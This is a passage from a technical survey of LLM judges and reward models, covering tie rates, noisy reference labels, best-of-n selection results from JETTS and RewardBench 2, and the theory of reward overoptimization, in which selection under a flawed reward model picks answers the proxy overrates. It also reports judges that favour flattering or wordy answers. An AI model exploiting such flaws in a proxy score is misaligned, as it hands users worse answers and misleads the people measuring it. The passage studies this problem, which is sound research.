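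A tie can also be the right verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on MT-Bench answers matched in quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, they frequently gave both the same score. When they compared the answers, they tended to reject a tie even though the prompt offered one, and they favoured assertive, wordy or flattering answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the average gap between the scores of two answers was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On many questions with almost no gap, the judges still named a winner when asked to compare, and often named a different one when asked again. A forced verdict on such a pair is little better than a coin toss. Repeating the comparison a few times would show how many of the new verdicts are this unreliable, though a stable verdict could still reflect a stable bias.

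### Finer scores

A finer scale is another way to avoid ties, and it keeps the cost at one call per candidate. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models score answers to 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred to the other. They tried a scale from 1 to 5 and a scale from 1 to 10. Their results for two of the judges show why removing ties isn't enough:

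| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 51% |

The longer scale removed half of InternLM's ties, and InternLM ranked about half of the newly separated pairs correctly. Llama 70B ranked about two thirds of its newly separated pairs correctly. A lower tie rate therefore isn't evidence of a better judge unless the tester also checks whether the separated pairs were ranked correctly.

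Girrbach and colleagues then calculated scores from the judge's probabilities. Before a judge writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every number it might write. The average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is a much finer score. If a judge gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the score is 8.4. If the probabilities for another answer are 70% and 30%, the score is 8.3, although the judge would most likely write "8" for both. The researchers also asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Compared with ratings from 1 to 10 and random tie-breaking, these methods raised average pairwise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. They require access to the model's probabilities, which developers don't always have.

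Where those probabilities aren't available, the judge can score each answer several times and average the results. In a 500-prompt trial, Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and averaging took five times as many calls.

### The ceiling from imperfect reference labels

Errors in the reference labels also distort a test, even if the judge never ties. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that the judge picks it with probability p and that the reference label is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

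$$\text{agreement} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)$$

If reference labels are right 80% of the time, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs agrees with them on 74%, a judge that is right on 80% agrees on 68%, and a perfect judge agrees on 80%. The 10-point difference in accuracy between the first two judges shrinks to a 6-point difference in agreement, so detecting it reliably takes nearly three times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels.

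Labels of this quality are not unusual. Two people who each labeled 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would agree on 68% of pairs. Feng and colleagues cite lower rates of agreement between human raters in two well-known datasets, 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench.

The same problem can lower measured recovery. Landesberg and Narayan ran GPT-5 at a setting where its scores vary from one run to the next, and they scored each answer only once. Differences within prompts make up 19% of the variance in the reference scores, so random variation equal to about a tenth of the total variance could account for half of that 19%. If it did, a perfect judge would show a recovery of 71% in the normal model, and a judge with a measured within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would have a true correlation of 0.38. Landesberg's main result may therefore make the judge look worse than it was.

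Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the judge and the reference both favour long answers, they agree on some pairs where both are wrong. If the reference labels are right 80% of the time, a judge that copied them all would show 100% agreement but be right only 80% of the time. A judge whose errors were independent of the reference's couldn't exceed 80% agreement, so a judge that scores 85% must share some of the reference's mistakes.

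## Measured best-of-n results for judges and reward models

Several research groups have compared the benchmark accuracy of judges and reward models with the quality of the answers they choose. They had many judges or reward models choose from the same candidates, then checked the chosen answers. Those with higher benchmark scores usually chose better answers, but the size of the gain was hard to predict. Some judges chose worse answers than the model would have given without a judge.

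### Ten judges choosing among ten answers

Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges on their benchmark, JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling). The judges were language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned for judging. Eight other models wrote the answers, using three maths, three coding and two instruction-following datasets. All ten candidate answers to a prompt came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing a stronger model's style.

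One of the ten was the *greedy* answer, which a model writes by taking the most probable word-piece at every step. The other nine involved random sampling, which lets in more mistakes, so the greedy answer is usually better than a random pick. It also needs no judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure a judge against it, with a score they call helpfulness:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{greedy answer}}{\text{best choice} - \text{greedy answer}}$$

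This is the recovery formula with the greedy answer in place of the random pick. A judge can therefore have positive recovery but negative helpfulness. The table shows this for Llama 3.1 8B on the school word problems in GSM8K. The last two columns are calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results.

| How the answer was chosen | Right answers | Recovery | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 82.1% | 0% | −0.33 |
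| Prometheus-2 7B | 85.2% | 22% | −0.04 |
| Greedy answer, no judge | 85.7% | 25% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | 87.1% | 35% | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 88.9% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Best reward model | 90.4% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Majority vote, no judge | 90.8% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 91.4% | 65% | 0.53 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 93.7% | 81% | 0.75 |
| Perfect choice | 96.4% | 100% | 1 |

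Best-of-n selection with Prometheus-2 7B did better than random selection but slightly worse than greedy decoding, which requires no sampling or judging.

The averages over all datasets and answering models were much lower. The recovery column below is a rough conversion, because it is calculated as if an average of many ratios came from a single test.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Recovery, roughly |
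|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 17% |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 4% |
| Random pick | −0.193 | 0% |

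All ten judges beat a random pick, but four of them did worse than the greedy answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with RewardBench, a widely used 2024 benchmark of answer pairs from Lambert and colleagues. Judges that did well on one generally did well on the other. But the two Skywork-Critic judges differ by only about 4 points of accuracy on RewardBench. Someone who saw only that difference would reasonably choose the 8B version, which is far cheaper to run, and would lose most of the larger judge's gain over the greedy answer.

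The two answers in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one from its formatting or style. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably part of the reason why small judges look almost as good as large ones there. The normal model suggests another part. In that model, recoveries of 19% and 31% correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 56% and 60%, which are also 4 points apart. The gap between the two judges may have been just as small on the JETTS candidates, but at a level of accuracy where each point adds much more recovery. (This is only an illustration, since most JETTS answers are simply right or wrong and don't fit the normal model.)

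### Where the judges helped

The judges helped most on instruction following, less on maths, and were mostly harmful on code. No judge reliably improved on the greedy answer in coding tasks, and judges that were larger relative to the model that wrote the code did no better. In maths, relative size mattered a lot. When the judge had about a tenth as many parameters as the answering model, its choices were on average worse than the greedy answer.

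Results also differed within a subject. With pairwise comparisons, the judges helped on GSM8K and MATH but not on CHAMP, another set of maths problems. They helped on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. AlpacaEval's scores come from GPT-4 Turbo, which compares each answer with one of its own. The judges may have chosen better answers, or just answers of the kind GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer. This uncertainty is the problem with the fifth premise, that the downstream score measures what the labels were meant to track.

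For GSM8K and MATH, a simpler method is to return the final answer that most of the ten candidates agree on. This majority vote takes no judge calls, and no judge beat it reliably. On GSM8K, only SFR-Judge 70B and Skywork-Critic 70B did substantially better, and only when a fairly weak model had written the answers. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B did. A gain over the greedy answer in maths is therefore weak evidence that the judge was worth using. Majority voting doesn't work for essays or most code, where candidates rarely match.

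Comparing candidates in pairs generally worked better than scoring each from 1 to 5, though it took nine times as many calls. Landesberg found no such advantage in small best-of-4 trials, but his judges scored from 0 to 100, which can distinguish good answers more finely than a five-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues tested three reward models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, and they did well for their size. The best result among them was higher than that of every judge except the two strongest 70B judges, and a reward model needs only one call per candidate. The comparison included no 70B reward model, so it doesn't show that judges are better than reward models of the same size.

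Fine-tuning a model to judge had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B without this fine-tuning, prompted with SFR-Judge's instructions, chose answers about as good overall as the greedy ones. Fine-tuned judges of similar size were clearly better on instruction following and somewhat better on maths, but worse on code, sometimes much worse. The prompted Llama model was the only judge in JETTS that relied on a prompt alone, so the benchmark offers little evidence about large general-purpose models, which many developers now prompt as judges.

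Zhou and colleagues also had the judges guide the model while it was writing an answer. The model proposed ten next lines, the judge kept the best five, and the model continued each of those in two ways. The best judge reached a helpfulness of 0.138, compared with 0.195 for a 7B reward model trained to score individual steps of maths solutions.

In a third task, the judge wrote a critique and the model revised its answer up to nine times. No judge's critiques led to answers better than both the greedy answer and ordinary best-of-10. The researchers read more than 100 of these revisions and found that some judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow, while others criticized minor style issues in correct answers. Some of these criticisms led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

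### A best-of-16 test of 113 reward models

JETTS compares a few judges in detail. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more models, most of them reward models, and measured how closely benchmark scores tracked best-of-n results.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. RMB, an earlier benchmark that Enyu Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, also included sets with one winner and several losers, but a language model decided which answers were better. Malik and colleagues wanted answers that were right or wrong in a more objective sense. If a reward model is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. This partly explains why scores are about 20 points lower than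 on the original RewardBench.

About 70% of the prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots and had not been published before. Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to measure the selected answers, so a high correlation between benchmark and test scores may come partly from the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty common tests and found no overlap.

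The prompts fall into six areas, and the final score is the plain average of the six:

- In factuality, the wrong answers contain errors that are often subtle, and two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- In precise instruction following, a program checks a constraint such as "answer without the letter u".
- In maths, the researchers checked every item by hand, because automatic grading was unreliable.
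- In safety, the right answer declines a request that a model shouldn't fully carry out, and the three wrong answers comply with it.
- In focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question from the one asked.
- In ties, several answers are equally correct, such as the colours of the rainbow. A good reward model should score them all above the wrong answers without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

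Prompted judges and trained reward models had different strengths. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall, and the best general-purpose model prompted as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5. Gemini scored higher in maths (89.8 against 77.6) but much lower in focus (80.5 against 98.4). Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its scores are not a guide to what prompted judges can do now.

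For the best-of-n test, Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 candidates for prompts from seven tests. These covered maths, coding, reasoning, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models scored the same candidates, and the researchers measured the quality of the answers with the highest scores. Across the 113, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87. (In reinforcement learning the link was much weaker.)

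The factuality score was the best single predictor. The maths score predicted both maths and coding results well. Correlations were weaker for IFEval and for PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. Malik and colleagues point out that results on these two tests also correlated less with results on the other tests, so the tasks may be the reason rather than the benchmark. JETTS found no benefit from judges on IFEval.

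The candidates came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet preference-tuned. Malik and colleagues chose this weaker model deliberately. They had also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the fully trained version of Tulu 3 8B, but these models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between. With these stronger models, results on the different tests no longer correlated even with each other.

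This was a reasonable decision for an experiment meant to compare reward models, but the 0.87 is less useful to a developer whose model already solves most of these problems. Models have improved a great deal since, so a similar experiment today would need much harder problems.

### Twenty reward models and questions about culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in ten languages. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 sets of four answers to questions about customs, values, safety and idioms, and the task is again to find the one suitable answer in each set. The researchers produced the unsuitable answers by giving language models reference material about the wrong culture.

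In the best-of-n test, 20 trained reward models each chose among 16 candidate answers. Four models each wrote candidates for three question sets, giving twelve comparisons. In each comparison, the researchers ranked the reward models by the quality of their chosen answers and correlated this ranking with the one from CARB. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and ten of the twelve were 0.61 or higher. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers on two of the question sets, while the third, Include-base-44, has known correct answers. The correlations on that set were between 0.61 and 0.77, so the link between the two rankings doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings.

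Zhang and colleagues also report that M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, predicts these results much less well than CARB does, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.41. However, the paper gives the same reward models different best-of-n ranks in the two analyses, which is a problem for the comparison because the quality of a reward model's choices doesn't depend on which benchmark is used to predict it. For example, with Gemma 2 9B writing the candidates for Include-base-44, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks third in the CARB analysis and last in the M-RewardBench analysis.

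The difference changes the result a lot. For Gemma 2 9B on the question set BLEnD, the reported correlations are 0.77 for CARB and 0.41 for M-RewardBench. M-RewardBench's correlation rises to about 0.76 if both calculations use the ranks from the CARB analysis. The correlations for CARB may well be sound, but the claim that CARB predicts much better than M-RewardBench isn't reliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

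Seven of the ten highest scorers on CARB were general-purpose models prompted as judges, but all 20 models in the best-of-n test were trained reward models. The study therefore doesn't show whether those prompted judges would also have chosen the best answers. Landesberg's comparison of five prompted judges is more direct evidence, though it relies on the doubtful reference scores already described.

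### Choosing between two good reward models

A correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models means that models with high benchmark scores generally choose much better answers than models with low scores. But developers usually have to pick from two or three good models whose scores are a few points apart, and the same benchmark can be much worse at predicting which of several similar models will choose better answers.

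Suppose that best-of-n results rise in a straight line with the benchmark score, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. If the correlation across all models is r, then in a group whose scores are only k times as spread out it is

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 in a group of reward models with half the spread and to 0.51 in a group with a third of it. It falls because the differences between the models are smaller compared with the scatter, not because the benchmark or the reward models are worse.

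Malik and colleagues published individual scores for 17 of their reward models on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks. They deliberately made three of these models bad by reversing labels in the training data. One of the three scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and averaged 20.8 on the best-of-16 test. The 14 ordinary models had best-of-16 averages between 48.0 and 56.4. The table shows illustrative correlations, calculated from the published scores, between each benchmark and the best-of-16 average, with and without the three bad models.

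| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | The 14 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

All five benchmarks look excellent when the bad models are included, and the original RewardBench looks slightly better than its successor. When the bad models are removed, the original is clearly the worst of the five. These figures are imprecise because there are only fourteen models, several of which differ only in their training settings. The 95% interval for the 0.43, for example, runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

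Across the 14 models, the strongest predictor was agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena, which is one half of PPE, a 2024 benchmark from Frick and colleagues. The models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on it, so differences of a point or two in agreement went with real differences in the chosen answers. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that a small gain in agreement can improve best-of-n choices. The other half of PPE, which tests correctness, also had a high correlation, but this is less surprising because it uses problems from MATH and IFEval, which were both in the best-of-16 test.

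Much of the original RewardBench's poor result comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data, which its makers curated to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. These models scored 88.3 and 87.1 on RewardBench but averaged only 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-16. Another reward model, trained on the Tulu 3 preference data, scored 76.2 on RewardBench but had a higher best-of-16 average of 51.5. Without the two Skywork-only models, the correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.80 for RewardBench and from 0.65 to 0.86 for RewardBench 2.

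A larger lead on RewardBench 2 wasn't much more reliable than a smaller one either. Among the 14 ordinary models, the higher scorer had the better best-of-16 average in 25 of the 33 pairs less than five points apart (76%) and 44 of the 57 pairs at least five points apart (77%). Ten of the 13 exceptions in the second group involved one of the Skywork-only models.

A developer comparing two reward models should therefore check what data each was trained on before relying on a score gap of even ten points. If the data was similar, the higher score is a reasonable guide, though it will sometimes be wrong. A more direct test, which requires no training, is to have both reward models choose among candidates from the model that will write the answers.

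## Systematic judge errors when there are more candidates

Most of the tests in the last section used 10 or 16 candidates. A judge that chooses well among 16 may still choose badly among 1,000, so the third premise, that errors do not grow under stronger selection, may not hold. A candidate can get the highest score because it is very good or because the judge overrates it. A larger sample is more likely to contain both kinds of candidate. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often the second kind will appear, because a typical test pair contains two ordinary answers.

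*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If needless apologies are rare, a test on ordinary pairs will seldom include one, but a search through hundreds of candidates will probably find one.

### A flaw in one answer out of fifty

Suppose that a judge ranks every pair correctly, except that it puts one kind of bad answer above everything else, and that 2% of the model's answers are of this kind. (This is an illustration, not a measurement.) The judge makes a mistake only when exactly one answer in a pair is bad, which happens with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 96%. In best-of-n, however, a bad answer wins whenever there is at least one among the candidates, and the probability of that is

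$$1 - 0.98^n$$

The table compares this judge with an equally accurate one that makes only random errors, as in the normal model. Quality is in standard deviations from the average ordinary answer, and the bad answers are three standard deviations below it.

| Candidates | Chance that a bad answer wins | Quality chosen, systematic error | Quality chosen, random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 | 0 |
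| 4 | 8% | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.53 | 2.33 |

Both judges would score 96% on an agreement test. If a judge's errors are random, adding candidates never lowers the quality of its choices on average. The judge with the systematic error would look useful in a trial with 4 candidates, but the quality of its choices peaks at about 6, and beyond about 26 it does worse than a random pick.

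### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

Researchers use the term *overoptimization* for this decline, in which true quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. To compare results, they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how strongly a system selects. Here, it measures how much selection has changed the mix of answers that users see.

Rank every answer the model might write by the judge's score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Choosing the highest of n multiplies the probability of an answer at u by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. Since log u averages −1/n for them, the result is

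$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 16 candidates, 3.17 with 64, and 5.93 with 1,024. If there are no ties, it depends only on the number of candidates, so it is the same for a perfect judge and a useless one.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with this distance. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies then chose among a GPT-3 model's answers, and the gold model scored the choices.

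The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average score set to zero, this curve fitted the best-of-n results:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it later. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. For example, if quality peaked at 16 candidates, the gain would disappear at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

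For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two methods.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out labels were equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This supports the view that reward models that score better on a label test make better choices, at least when they share an architecture and a source of labels.

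The labels always matched the gold model's preferences, so the decline didn't come from labelling mistakes. Independent normal noise in the proxy's score couldn't have caused it either, as the normal model shows. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect features such as length, which may correlate with quality in the training data but not among the extreme answers that selection picks. Their gold model was only a substitute for human judgement, and both it and the GPT-3 models are now very old.

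### Which errors make quality fall

Later theory explains when a decline can happen. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the factor $n u^{n-1}$. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of judge scores. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, the average quality of the chosen answer is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

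V can fall as n grows only if Q falls over some range of scores, so that higher-scoring answers in that range are worse on average. In the 2% example, Q rises until the top 2% and then drops sharply.

Gui and colleagues then consider a judge whose score is true quality plus an independent error, with quality limited to a fixed range. With normally distributed errors, the chosen answer's quality never falls as n grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat more extreme values, quality levels off. If very large errors are more common still, as in a Student t distribution, high scores eventually carry almost no information about quality. Even random errors can therefore make the chosen answer no better than a random one, though they don't make it worse.

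Adding candidates can lower the quality of the chosen answer when the judge's errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones. The judge may underrate most bad answers, but best-of-n picks the few that it greatly overrates. In one simulation where quality declined this way, the judge still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong. Pairwise accuracy determines whether going from one candidate to two helps, as the formula for a knockout round also showed. With many candidates, the outcome depends on whether the highest scores go to right or wrong answers.

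Suppose that the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

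$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Small differences in the spread of scores can change $n^\star$ a great deal, even between judges with nearly the same accuracy. Suppose right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the judge is right on 73% of mixed pairs and $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, the judge is right on 71% and $n^\star$ is about 7. The formula is rough and tends to put the crossing too early. If half of all answers are right, a more exact calculation puts it at tens of thousands of candidates in the first case and about 50 in the second.

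### How often real reward models fail

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case best-of-n gets worse without limit as n grows. On some problems, it falls short of a good alternative policy by an amount that grows roughly as ε√n, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on a prompt's sampled answers. As in Sriraman and Block's bound, the n comes from how much selection can favour a rare answer.

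Their experimental results were less alarming. They sampled about 20,000 answers per prompt and tested four reward models with 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small model from 2024. The "cautious" columns show results for a remedy described below.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious |
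|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Only the smallest reward model made the answers worse than no selection at all. This happened on GSM8K and possibly on a set of maths and chemistry questions, where the estimate was very uncertain. The other reward models still produced large gains with thousands of candidates, though some of them might have done even better with fewer.

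Gui and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy peaks and then falls as the number of candidates grows. In one test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. None of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically reliable decline. The researchers produced a decline only by hiding the question from the reward models. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 then peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256.

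They also used the public answer sets from PPE, with 32 answers per prompt from four models on five tasks. Reliable declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. On code, the judges in JETTS also failed to improve on the greedy answer, and Findeis and colleagues' ordinary judges did worse than guessing. A developer selecting among many programs has good reason to check for this problem first.

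Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, report that best-of-n let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 candidates as with 1. The study was small and used film reviews, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

Overall, the recent results suggest that overoptimization is uncommon with reasonably good reward models and a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, at least for questions with checkable answers. The evidence doesn't cover essays or advice, where a bias toward length or polish may do more harm. It also comes from reward models, and none of these experiments had a prompted judge choose among hundreds of candidates, which would be expensive.

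### Tests that reveal the problem

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how much overoptimization they lead to. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) investigated which accuracy tests best predict this difference.

For each of 14 reward models, they sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve twice, once to the reward model's scores and once to the correctness of its choices. Their measure of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the correctness curve. Zero means every gain in score is matched by a gain in correctness. Measuring it takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less computation would be useful.

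The paper compared 16 test designs. For seven of them, the table shows how much of the variation in overoptimization the test score explained (r²), with two different models writing the candidates.

| Right answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r², MetaMATH-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
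| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants from GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, which the original RewardBench uses for maths, predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407, while the unaligned GPT-4 tended to be wordy, so a reward model could often find the right answer by its length. The third design also uses single pairs, but it predicted overoptimization well. Pairwise accuracy was therefore useful when the pairs were suitable, so the problem lies as much with the first premise as with the third.

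Test questions with several wrong answers reveal a judge's errors more often because the right answer has to beat all of them, as in best-of-n. If a judge scores 2% of wrong answers above the right one, the error shows up in 2% of questions with one wrong answer and 17% of questions with nine.

Kim and colleagues found that reward models with less overoptimization also gave better best-of-64 results. On MATH-500 this is partly expected, because the best-of-64 result is a point on the curve used to measure overoptimization. But the link also held on a separate set of Chinese college-entrance problems. It held for policies trained with PPO too (r² above 0.7), though the tests that best predicted overoptimization weren't the ones that best predicted PPO results. The study used only 14 reward models, so small differences between the designs mean little.

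Gui and colleagues tried a more direct test, comparing the true quality of the highest-scored answers with the average quality of all answers to the same prompt. The test reliably predicted where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did so about as well. Accuracy is therefore informative about the risk of overoptimization, even though it can miss a rare flaw.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues use half of the labelled data to choose the limit and the other half to check that it improves the results. This method needs true labels for a sample of answers, and it can't show what would happen with more candidates than the sample contains.

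Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the judge's scores, treats the higher-scoring group as the right answers, and stops sampling if $n^\star$ is below the planned number of candidates. The assumption that the higher-scoring group is right is the rule's weak point, because in the 2% example that group would be the bad answers.

The cautious method in Huang and colleagues' table doesn't always return the top-scored candidate. It gives each candidate a weight

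$$w = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{score} - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and accepts candidates at random in proportion to their weights. The system sets λ so that the weights average 1, and the developer sets β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves), which keeps the choice closer to a random pick when it is larger. Since scores have an upper limit, so do the weights. If no answer can become more than four times as likely as in a single sample, the bad answers in the 2% example can make up at most 8% of choices, however many candidates the system samples.

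On GSM8K, this prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two largest. The comparison also favours the method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who can tune β on labelled answers could tune n instead and might get much of the same benefit.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed another approach, which is to combine several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites later evidence that such ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. This is to be expected if the reward models learned from similar data, because when one overrates an answer, the others may well overrate it too.

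## Label accuracy and the model trained on the labels

A judge's labels can be used to choose among candidates or to train a model. For training, the fourth premise is that more correct labels give a better policy. This premise is easiest to analyze in DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

### What wrong labels do in DPO

Take a pair with a truly better answer $y_+$ and a truly worse one $y_-$. DPO works on the margin

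$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}$$

which is zero before training and rises as the policy shifts towards the better answer. With a correct label the loss is −log σ(m), and with a wrong one it is −log σ(−m). If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

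and differentiating it shows that training pushes m upwards with strength

$$\sigma(-m) - e$$

(The calculations that follow from this are illustrations, not measurements.) At the start, σ(−m) is ½, so the push is ½ − e. That is a fraction 1 − 2e of the push from perfect labels, or 40% at 70% accuracy and 60% at 80%. As m grows, the push weakens, and it reaches zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

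where the wrong labels pull back as hard as the right ones push forward. The limit is 0.85 at 70% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%.

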